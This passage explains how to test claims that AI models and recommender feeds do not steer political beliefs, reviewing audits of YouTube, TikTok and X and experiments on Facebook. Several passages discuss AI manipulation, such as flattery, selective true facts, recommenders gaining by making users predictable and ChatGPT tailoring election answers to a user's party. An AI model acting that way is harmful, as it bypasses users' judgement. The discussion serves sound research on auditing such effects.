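# How to show that a deployed AI system is not steering its users' beliefs

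## What would have to be shown, and the methods on offer

A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing items, such as posts or videos, for each user. YouTube and X use recommender systems for their feeds. A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, uses a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more of it) to write replies to a user. People get political information from both. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally, and 39 percent said they had used it to make sense of politics, even if only rarely.

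A feed or an assistant steers its users if it systematically pushes their beliefs in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers have looked for steering in feeds for years, and some of their methods may also work for assistants. A company that wants to say its assistant steers nobody has to specify what it is claiming, because the statement can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

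### How each system reaches a user's beliefs

A feed influences its users only through how it selects and orders things that other people have made. The software predicts which items in a large pool each user will click, watch or answer, and puts the most likely ones near the top. Someone who sees forty clips of border crossings in a week, and none of a citizenship ceremony, may end up with a view of immigration that no single clip argued for. The user's clicks then feed the next round of predictions, so their views can drift without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points to an incentive that could make this drift worse, which is that predictable users can be easier to keep engaged, so a recommender may gain from changing people in ways that make them predictable.

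An assistant writes the item itself. After the model has learnt from a large body of text, the developer trains it further by rewarding the kinds of reply the developer wants. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company rewards, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The provider can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and many products now add a memory of the user's earlier conversations. The resulting reply is probably one that nobody has read before, and it will differ somewhat if the same person asks again. It can influence the reader through which facts it includes or omits, what it puts first, and how warmly it words each side. A refusal to answer can also influence the reader.

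An assistant is harder to test than a feed. A tester can collect the videos that a feed recommends and score each one for political slant by a stated method. No such catalogue exists for an assistant's replies. Many of them disappear when the user closes the page, and as Metaxa and Engler point out, if nobody asked an assistant a question last month, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then.

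### Four things that "not steering" can mean

- *The output claim*: what the system gives people has no slant.
- *The sameness claim*: the system does not expose different users to different political pictures.
- *The belief claim*: the system does not change what people believe.
- *The design claim*: nobody designed the system to push anyone.

One question is enough to pull these apart: should the country let in fewer immigrants?

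Companies mostly test the output claim. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five political wordings. The border appears as a neutral question about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, as a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative question, and in two angry versions, one about children dying while they seek asylum and one about an invasion. A second model then grades the replies for faults such as covering only one side or amplifying the user's own stance. OpenAI found its models close to objective on the calm wordings and moderately biased on the angry ones, with the angry liberal wordings exerting the stronger pull. (The test leaves out web search, where an assistant selects sources much as a feed selects posts.)

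Even if an assistant passed that test perfectly on immigration, the belief claim could still be false. A user who thinks illegal crossings have doubled may well change his mind about the policy after learning from a balanced reply that they fell. A reply can also lean hard towards closing the border without changing the reader's view, because he already agreed or because he didn't trust it.

The sameness claim and the output claim can also each be true when the other is false. An assistant that gave everybody the same lopsided answer about immigration would treat all users alike and still slant every reply. There is some evidence for the opposite case, in which answers differ between users but show no slant on average. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that the Princeton center ran in the last days before the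 2026 US midterm elections. In the audit, 160 people in five states sent the same election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off, and two AI judges scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The shift is small, somewhere near a tenth of a point on the judges' scale, and the results are preliminary. But a shift to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans can cancel out in an average, so an auditor who pooled all the accounts could correctly report no slant even if two neighbours got different answers about the same Senate race. The audit also measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether anybody's beliefs moved.

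Some people would call that tailoring a kind of neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers can only approximate it, and lists several ways to do so across a whole system. Under uniform neutrality, the answer to a question stays about the same whatever the system knows about the user. In the paper's notation, M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the system, x the question, and K and L two different sets of background data. Under reflective neutrality, the system's leaning matches each user's own, which deliberately breaks the claim that users get the same answers. The paper also describes how individually harmless outputs can add up to a biased system. For example, an assistant that refuses political requests from only one side is biased overall, even though no single refusal expresses an opinion.

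Lawyers and procurement officers favor the design claim. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) passed on to federal agencies a presidential order that developers of the language models they buy "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model cards (a developer's summary of how it trained and tested a model), and they may ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests. So even a rule about intent relies partly on evidence about outputs, which is understandable given Fisher and colleagues' view that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent.

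An assistant can slant every answer on immigration even when the design claim is true. If its training text contains better arguments for one side, its replies may lean that way without anyone intending it. An engineer could also try to tilt the answers and fail. Anthropic warns that its own system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, is not foolproof, and a partisan prompt might not be either.

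Political philosophers faced this problem before AI assistants existed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all be achieved together. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions influence the social climate whatever they do. Neutrality of aim is close to the design claim, and neutrality of effect is close to the belief claim. If Rawls was right, a developer who makes all four claims at once is promising too much.

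### Steering, manipulation and ordinary influence

The belief claim addresses steering most directly, since steering is a push on beliefs. Taken literally, though, it sets a standard nobody should want, because an assistant that never changed what anyone believed could not correct a mistake about how many immigrants a country admits, or teach anybody anything. Metaxa and Engler likewise regard persuasion as neither good nor bad in itself, because its net effect depends on how good the information is compared with what people would otherwise have read. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, go further and judge a model's influence by whether it resembles that of organised public deliberation.

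Honest influence can push beliefs in one direction. If most users overestimate the number of immigrants, accurate answers will lower most of their estimates. This systematic effect counts as steering, though few people would object to it, so showing that a system steers its users does not by itself show that anyone did wrong.

Manipulation, the narrower and more serious charge, is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by informing them or giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and describes counterexamples to each.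 It also notes that choosing which true information to present might itself be manipulative, which is especially relevant to assistants. A reply on immigration could list five real crimes by immigrants and leave out the crime rate without containing a false sentence.

Many accounts of manipulation require a manipulator with an intention, which also makes them hard to apply to software. The encyclopedia describes a less demanding account by Michael Klenk, in which a manipulator is negligent and influences people without caring whether the method gives them any reason for what they end up believing. This seems to fit a feed optimized for clicks better than accounts that require a schemer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four separate axes, so a system can score high on one and low on another.

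Steering and manipulation can each occur without the other. An assistant that honestly corrects a common error steers its users without manipulating them. An assistant that flattered every user into holding their existing opinions more strongly would be manipulative, but it might not shift opinion overall in any particular direction. Developers seem more concerned with manipulation than with influence in general. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter" political views, which implies that some alteration is acceptable. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, includes human agency among the values that should guide its models.

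### Baselines, null results and confidence intervals

If zero influence is the wrong target, a test has to compare the system with an alternative, called the baseline. For a feed, the baseline is often the same posts in chronological order. The accounts that post most will fill most of such a feed, so this baseline is not neutral.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit two thousand people who want to learn about immigration policy. They randomly assign half to use an assistant for a month and the other half to use a search engine, which is the baseline. Afterwards everyone rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly they favour lower immigration. The assistant group averages 51 and the search group 50.

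That one-point gap may be luck, since two random groups hardly ever have identical averages. A confidence interval expresses how much luck could matter. It is a range around the measured difference, and the usual 95 percent describes how reliable the method is: if researchers repeated the experiment many times and drew a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. Its width depends on how many people took part. With answers that spread as widely as opinions about immigration might (a standard deviation of 25 points), the same one-point gap gives:

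| People in each group | 95 percent confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | −5.9 to 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | −1.2 to 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 points |

The intervals in the upper two rows include zero, so each would be a null result, meaning that the study failed to detect an effect. A null result is not in itself evidence that the effect is zero. With 100 people in each group, the data are compatible with a shift of seven points towards lower immigration or five points the other way, so the study is too small to support a company's claim of "no effect". The study in the bottom row does detect an effect, but its result is the most reassuring of the three because the data are hard to reconcile with a shift of even two points.

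All of these figures measure the assistant's effect relative to a search engine, and the effect depends on the comparison. If the other half of the participants had watched a partisan news channel or read nothing, the assistant group would still have averaged 51, but the difference between the groups might have been −9 or 4.

### Three methods and a doubt

A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts that pose as users and record what the system gives them. The rationale is that controlled inputs are the best evidence, because if two accounts differ only in their apparent politics and keep receiving different outputs, the politics must explain the difference.

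A randomised exposure study assigns real people at random to different versions of a system and compares the groups afterwards. Researchers who prefer this method think that steering happens in people's minds, so the only good evidence of it is a difference between randomly assigned groups.

The platform's records show what the system served to its users, but outsiders can study them only under a data-access regime, meaning rules on who may obtain a company's data for research. On this view, the evidence that counts is what real users received across the whole platform, and test accounts and recruited volunteers are substitutes for it.

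Sceptics accept all three methods but doubt the conclusion that companies would like to draw from them. They argue that testing can put an upper limit on the amount of steering but can never show that there is none, because an audit covers only some questions on some days, an experiment always leaves a range of possible effects, and records contain only what the company kept. The logic is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on the limit. A regulator might still accept the bottom row of the table, which never gets to zero, if someone had decided beforehand how many points would be too many. A statistical procedure called an equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

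## Testing feeds with simulated users

Auditors can run a sock-puppet audit without the cooperation of the company that runs the feed. They open accounts as any member of the public would and record what the feed shows them. The company can't choose the questions or control what the auditors publish. Its terms of service may forbid automated accounts, but auditors have found legal grounds for using them anyway. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, for example, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) relied on a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that covers research into systemic risks.

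The method also avoids a problem with observing real people. When someone's feed fills up with videos against immigration, he may have searched for them or the software may have kept offering them, and his viewing record won't show how much each contributed. A puppet plays whatever its script lists, so a user's own preferences can't explain what appears in its feed.

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) set up 120 accounts on X. Most followed a fixed selection of news outlets and politicians, and none ever clicked on a post. Clicks would have started a feedback loop between each account and its feed, and the auditors wanted to see what X recommended before that happened.

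Simulated users can also represent people whom researchers rarely reach. Very few people watch mostly far-right news on YouTube, and they seldom volunteer for studies, but an auditor can simulate as many of them as the budget allows. The auditor can also test how a feed responds to a week of watching conspiracy videos without having to persuade a volunteer to watch them.

### One audit from start to finish

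*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 simulated users to test whether YouTube shows partisans more of what they already agree with, and whether it leads them towards extremes. Apart from its size, the procedure is fairly typical.

1. *Create the puppets.* Each puppet was an automated browser with its own cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor. The researchers didn't log in to Google accounts, because Google wants a phone number for each one. They assigned every puppet to one of five political positions, from very left to very right.
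2. *Train them.* Each puppet played 100 videos, drawn at random from its assigned position, for 30 seconds each. Training alone came to 9.93 million viewings of 23,735 different videos.
3. *Collect recommendations.* The researchers recorded the first eight videos on each puppet's homepage, which is about what a visitor sees without scrolling. The puppet then opened one of the training videos, called the seed, and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row, as autoplay would.
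4. *Score the slant of each video.* This used the video's audience on Twitter, as described below.
5. *Compare the groups.* The researchers checked whether puppets with different political histories received videos with different slants.

For the scoring, the researchers looked up people who had tweeted a link to the video and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed. The slant is then

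Slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. If the counts are 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the slant is 20/40, or +0.5, and the video counts as "right". From +0.6 upwards it counts as "very right". The score describes who shares a video and ignores what anybody says in it, so a left-wing clip that conservatives pass around to mock could come out as right-wing. Haroon and colleagues checked their scores against human judgements, and the method let them score individual videos where earlier auditors had given one label to a whole channel.

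The homepages matched the training, though far from perfectly. In the table, "own side" includes both left and very-left videos for the very-left puppets, and both right and very-right videos for the very-right puppets.

| Puppets trained on | First homepage video from own side | First eight from own side | First homepage video from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very-left videos | 77.0% | 57.2% | 16.2% |
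| Very-right videos | 81.7% | 68.7% | 8.3% |

YouTube could not have claimed that these homepages were the same for all users. The puppets trained on centrist videos are better evidence of whether it pushed everyone in one direction. Their first recommendation was centrist 30.1 percent of the time and right or very right 44.4 percent of the time. About thirty extra puppets, which had played equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos, also got homepages that leaned heavily to the right. Haroon and colleagues read this as a sign of right-wing bias in the algorithm. It could also reflect which videos were available, since a system that favours popular videos will lean right if the popular political videos do.

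Following the "up next" trail changed the slant of recommendations less than YouTube's critics had feared. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos rose to 1.7 times its starting level after one step, then fell, but was still 37 percent above the start at step 20. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly flat. The videos hardly became more extreme. The average slant of very-right videos in the very-right trail went from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of very-left videos in the very-left trail went from −0.75 to −0.79. With millions of recommendations, even shifts this small are statistically significant, so the researchers sensibly judged them by their size.

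They did find more recommendations of channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. The share rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth. Those are low figures, but 36 percent of the puppets met at least one such channel along the trail. (The lists are broad. They include QAnon and white-identity channels, and also channels labelled "Socialist" or "ReligiousConservative".)

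An earlier version of the study had reached a more negative conclusion a year before, with the same number of training views. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". Anyone citing this audit for or against radicalisation should check which version they have.

### What the user would have watched anyway

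If a very-right puppet receives very-right videos, YouTube has responded to its history, but it hasn't necessarily made anybody's viewing more partisan. A person with the same history might have picked even more partisan videos unaided. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary audits can't determine whether the recommender has this effect. Such audits record what a rule-following program would see, but have no baseline for what the user would have chosen without the recommender.

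The researchers selected 125 stretches of YouTube viewing, each 120 videos long, from the ratings company Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 came from people who watched almost entirely centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. The far right accounted for only about 1 percent of all the histories, so the researchers heavily over-represented it to have enough such viewers to study.

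For each stretch, four logged-in bots played the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube then had the same information about all four. One of them, the control, went on to play the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three dropped the person's choices and obeyed a rule: play the top "up next" video in the sidebar, or a random video from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers ran most of these experiments more than once, since YouTube gives somewhat different recommendations even to identical accounts. Then they subtracted:

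user preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose the control bot's videos average 0.15 on the partisanship score and the "up next" bot's videos average 0.05. Both bots had the same viewing history before the second half, so the gap of 0.10 comes from who chose the videos after that. In this case, the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender did. A negative gap would have meant that the recommender was pulling people towards partisan material.

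The gap was positive under all three rules, averaging 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. These averages are small, but the gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for every far-right video in the first 60, so it would be about 0.06 to 0.09 wider for someone who had watched 30 of them. The gap did not change as the bots kept watching, which is evidence against recommendations gradually drawing viewers towards more extreme videos. The team got similar results with far-left viewers, and when bots subscribed to the person's favourite channels.

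A second experiment measured how long YouTube goes on recommending far-right videos to someone who has lost interest in them. Bots played 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar's recommendations looked the same as a moderate viewer's. A longer far-right history, of 120 videos, made no difference to the sidebar. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Its recommendations also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still turning up 90 videos after the switch, and the longer history slowed the change.

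These results are more consistent with Haroon and colleagues' results than the two papers' conclusions suggest. After playing only very-right videos, Haroon's very-right puppets got a very-right video in first place 65.5 percent of the time, which is much more often than centrist puppets did but well below the 100 percent in their own viewing history. Both papers' data are consistent with a recommender that gives partisans more partisan videos than it gives other people, but fewer than partisans pick for themselves. Whether this counts as amplification depends on whether the baseline is what other people are given or what partisans pick.

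One weakness of the subtraction is that the control bot's last 60 videos came from a person who used YouTube with recommendations on, so he probably found some of them by clicking recommendations. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped his tastes. The experiment estimates the effect of letting the recommender choose a user's next 60 videos, but not how much it has already influenced the user.

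Moving users towards moderate views is also influence, even if it is welcome. Since the far-left results were similar, the pull seems to be towards the centre from both extremes, and it wouldn't necessarily favour either party.

### Why audits of one platform disagree

Two audits published in 2023 disagreed about the political lean of YouTube's recommendations in the United States. Haroon's team reported that the recommendations leaned right, while a team at New York University Abu Dhabi reported that they leaned left, a finding its members recount in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Auditors have also disagreed about whether YouTube pushes viewers towards popular mainstream videos or towards obscure and extreme ones.

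Some of this disagreement may come from the auditors' settings. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) ran pairs of audits within seconds of each other that differed in only one setting, such as which seed video the puppet opened. They also compared identical audits to learn how much recommendations vary when the settings stay the same.

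The seed video affected the recommendations more than the training videos did. Puppets that had played 32 fringe videos, on subjects such as the flat earth, and then opened a fringe seed got recommendations with 1.7 million views on average. When puppets with the same training opened a mainstream seed, the average was 4.9 million. Changing the seed therefore shifted the average by about 3.2 million views, while replacing all 32 training videos with mainstream ones shifted it by 2.2 to 2.5 million. YouTube apparently gives the most recently watched video a lot of weight, which is consistent with Hosseinmardi's finding that sidebar recommendations soon stop reflecting earlier viewing.

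The results also depend on how many recommendations the puppet follows. Recommendations one step from the seed averaged 13.7 million views, while those ten steps away averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. An auditor could therefore correctly report that YouTube promotes popular videos after one step, or that it drifts towards less popular ones over ten.

Several other choices made no detectable difference, including whether the puppet logged in or relied on cookies, and whether it played a tenth of each video or all of it. This somewhat reduces the concern that Haroon and colleagues' puppets never logged in. But Chandio and colleagues compared only a few audits for each setting, and their confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the effect of logging in runs from about −0.9 million to +1.0 million views, so they could have missed a fairly large effect. They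 also measured popularity, variety and topic but not political slant, which may respond differently to the same settings.

Still, the finding about seeds is a reason to look again at the two versions of Haroon's audit. The 2022 version describes a fixed seed video, and the 2023 version describes a seed drawn at random from the training videos. It isn't clear how much this difference contributed to the milder conclusion.

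An audit of TikTok can go wrong while the simulated accounts are being trained, before any recommendations are collected. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a pilot in which accounts watched many partisan election videos and did nothing else. TikTok's recommendations barely changed. If the researchers hadn't checked, they might have reported that TikTok treats left and right alike, when the training had simply failed to give the accounts a political profile. They changed the training and added a step to confirm that it had worked. Any audit that reports a null result needs to include such a step.

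### TikTok and X around the 2024 election

The Abu Dhabi team turned to TikTok in 2024 because its "For You" feed gives users little choice over what they see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, registered their plan before analysing the data. Every week from the end of April to early November, they opened 21 new accounts on 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, each account watched up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, except for some accounts in Georgia that skipped this step to serve as neutral accounts. For the next six days, each account watched whatever the feed played. The researchers then wiped the phones and started again. They attempted 567 runs and could use 323, which yielded about 284,000 recommendations.

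Three language models classified the transcripts by vote, labeling whether each video was political and which party it helped or attacked. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5 percent more material that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more material from the other side. Nearly all of that second gap came from videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2 percent of what Democratic accounts saw but only 5.8 percent of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both groups (2.9 percent for Democratic accounts and 2.3 percent for Republican ones).

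The team built 48 models of a feed that recommends videos purely by public measures such as likes, plays and follower counts, and the real skew was larger than these models predicted. This makes it less likely that the skew arose simply because Republican videos were more popular that year, though TikTok has measures of engagement that outsiders can't see. The skew could also come from the training. Of the 12 Democratic channels, 8 belonged to office-holders, whereas the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch, it could produce such a gap without any regard to party. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't tell whether anyone at TikTok intended the skew, so the audit is evidence against the output and sameness claims but leaves the design claim open. Its coverage is also limited, because only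 about a quarter of the recommendations came with a transcript to classify.

Ye and colleagues collected 9.79 million posts from X in the six weeks around the same election. About half of an X feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed can't serve as the baseline for those posts, because the user would never have seen them without the algorithm. The researchers instead built a baseline from 30 accounts that followed both presidential candidates and a mix of centre-left and centre-right news outlets. Compared with this baseline, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both received more content from their own side and less from the other. Another 30 accounts followed nobody, like a new user's account, and their feeds leaned right.

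A study of TikTok a year later got different results. Pecher and colleagues ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and made them behave more realistically by having a language model read each video's transcript and decide whether the account should watch, like and bookmark the video or skip it. TikTok showed accounts interested in only one side of US politics mostly videos from that side. The proportion was similar for left and right and didn't drift over 15 days. In January 2026 the team added four accounts that liked videos from both sides. Their feeds leaned clearly to the left, scoring −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means only left-leaning videos.

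Four accounts over nine days are weak evidence, and the researchers note that events in the United States that month may have filled TikTok with criticism of the government. Still, the lean is the opposite of the one in 2024. TikTok or the supply of videos may have changed between the two audits. The accounts also behaved differently, since Ibrahim's only watched videos while Pecher's also pressed buttons. With so many differences, nobody can tell which one reversed the result.

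Pecher's team also found that the feed showed six climate change videos in 15 days to the eight accounts with an interest in that subject, and 5,117 US politics videos to the eight with an interest in politics. All 16 accounts also liked any cooking video that came up, and cooking came to dominate the climate accounts' feeds. A comparison of left and right would miss the loss of climate videos, because a feed that drops a subject altogether has no slant on it to measure. Dropping the subject may still affect how much users think it matters.

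### Puppets, people and beliefs

One objection to these tests is that puppets don't behave like real viewers, who mix politics with football and recipes, ignore most of what a site suggests, and keep the same account for years. Haroon's puppets watched videos from one political position and accepted every "up next" video. Ibrahim's accounts lasted a week, and Hosseinmardi's bots fit months of viewing into two or three days.

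Auditors reply that much of this is deliberate. Haroon and colleagues say that their results describe what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and they make no claim about how many users do. Ye and colleagues kept non-political accounts out of their puppets' lists because a real person's interest in sport or music would have blurred the effect of politics. Other teams have imitated real behaviour more closely. Hosseinmardi's team replayed real histories, and Pecher's let a model react to each video. But once accounts react to what they see, two that began alike will soon behave differently, and the auditor must again separate the software's choices from the simulated user's. Replaying real histories alongside rule-following bots is probably the best compromise so far, but it requires a large panel's browsing records, which most auditors don't have.

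Exposure to content also does not prove a change in belief, as the auditors mostly acknowledge, and neither Haroon's team nor Ibrahim's measured anyone's opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues did survey 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had come to favour their own party. This suggests that the puppets' feeds resembled real ones, although the sample leaned Republican and respondents had to recall the past year. The survey did not test whether the feeds changed anyone's mind. Testing that requires a randomised exposure study, such as the one that a team ran on X.

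Auditors can say in their defence that a feed influences users only through what it selects. If puppets with very different histories all got the same mix of videos, and that mix matched a fair baseline, the feed would have little means of steering users. The baseline matters because a slant that every account shares disappears when the auditor subtracts the left-wing puppets' results from the right-wing puppets'. A study without neutral or balanced accounts could therefore miss a platform that pushes everyone the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues had neutral accounts in only one of their three states, because running more phones at once raised the risk that TikTok would detect them.

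Audit results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat several earlier TikTok audits. The researchers had to keep rewriting the code as the site changed, even during their own project, and when they got the audits to run, the findings had changed significantly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube overhauled its recommendations, because nobody outside the company can rebuild the old version to test it.

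The usual answer is to keep auditing. Haroon's team set up a website to publish daily recommendations for left, moderate and right puppets. Ibrahim's audit ran for 27 weeks, long enough to show that both parties' accounts got more one-sided feeds as the election approached. But continuous auditing works only if the platform doesn't notice it or chooses not to stop it. TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not collect any more data, so they never learned whether the skew outlasted the election.

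## Testing feeds with experiments on real users

To find out whether a feed steers beliefs, researchers have to ask real people what they think, because simulated accounts have no beliefs to change.

Surveying people who use different feeds is not enough to show whether a feed changed their beliefs, because people choose their feeds. In 2023, X let each user pick between an algorithmic feed, labelled "For you", and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The people who picked the chronological feed were older on average, and were more likely to be white, to be college graduates and to use X for hard news. If they disagreed with other users about immigration, the feed might be responsible, or they might already have held different views when they chose it. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but not for traits they didn't measure.

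Random assignment solves both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups should be alike on average in every respect, apart from luck. If their opinions later differ by more than luck can explain, the feed must be the cause. Andrew Guess, a political scientist who helped lead the best-known study of this kind, called such experiments "the holy grail" of his field in a statement published by Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-affairs school where he teaches.

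### The 2020 election experiment on Facebook and Instagram

That study began when researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approached two academics about studying the platforms' role in the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote (Center for Social Media and Politics, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, 2023).

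One of the experiments tested the algorithm as a whole. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random subset of consenting users from the default feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The rest kept the default. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so it covered the last weeks of the US presidential campaign and the dispute over the result. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook alone.

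The swap considerably changed what people saw. The table shows each kind of content's average share of participants' feeds and how much its amount rose or fell under the chronological feed.

| Content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
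| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports that the chronological feed also cut the time people spent on Facebook by 21 percent. Its writer had guessed 8 percent.

Guess and colleagues had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. But after three months they found no significant change in it, or in affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party), political knowledge or other key attitudes.

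Other experiments in the project removed or reduced one kind of content at a time. Removing reshared posts cut the political news in people's feeds by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but didn't detectably change their attitudes. Showing people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics didn't either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. It involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on candidates' favourability, turnout or polarisation.

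These experiments are strong because they changed real feeds during a real election. Low exposure is unlikely to explain the null results, since even the participants with chronological feeds spent 37 percent more time on the platforms than the average monthly user. Still, the project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they didn't know why attitudes had held steady. They said three months might be too short, people might get political information from many other places, or the platforms might have been around too long for a change in the feed to matter, a possibility that turned out to be important.

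### The control group's feed changed during the study

An experiment measures the difference between two feeds, so both have to be what the researchers think they are. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had changed the default feed, which was the baseline, and that the 2023 paper did not report this. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

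Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate how much this mattered. In the months after the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24 percent. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the default feed than in the chronological one. If the whole 24 percent fall applied to the control group, undoing it would shrink that gap to about 22 percent. This estimate is rough, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. But readers who concluded from the paper that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from bad sources may have been attributing the effect of a temporary fix to that algorithm.

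*Science*, which had published the original paper, ran the criticism with an editorial. The editorial said that Meta's emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The original authors replied in a letter published at the same time, Courthouse News reported. Their paper had already cautioned that a different alternative to the usual ranking might have produced different results. That caveat doesn't address Bagchi's complaint, which is about the feed they compared the alternative with.

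The criticism weakens the findings on exposure more than those on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the default feed unusually clean, the two groups differed more than usual in how much untrustworthy content they saw, yet their attitudes still came out alike. But nobody can now say how the chronological feed would have compared with the default feed in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that, although researchers register their plans in advance, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed during the study. They don't accuse Meta of having done this.

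### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that didn't need the company's cooperation. Any user of X could switch between two feeds in the settings, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study in the summer of 2023. At the outset, 3,759 of them (76 percent) were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 were using the chronological one. The study randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which they had been using. Some people in each group therefore kept their feed while others switched, so the study could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as turning it off. The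 Meta study had tested only turning it off.

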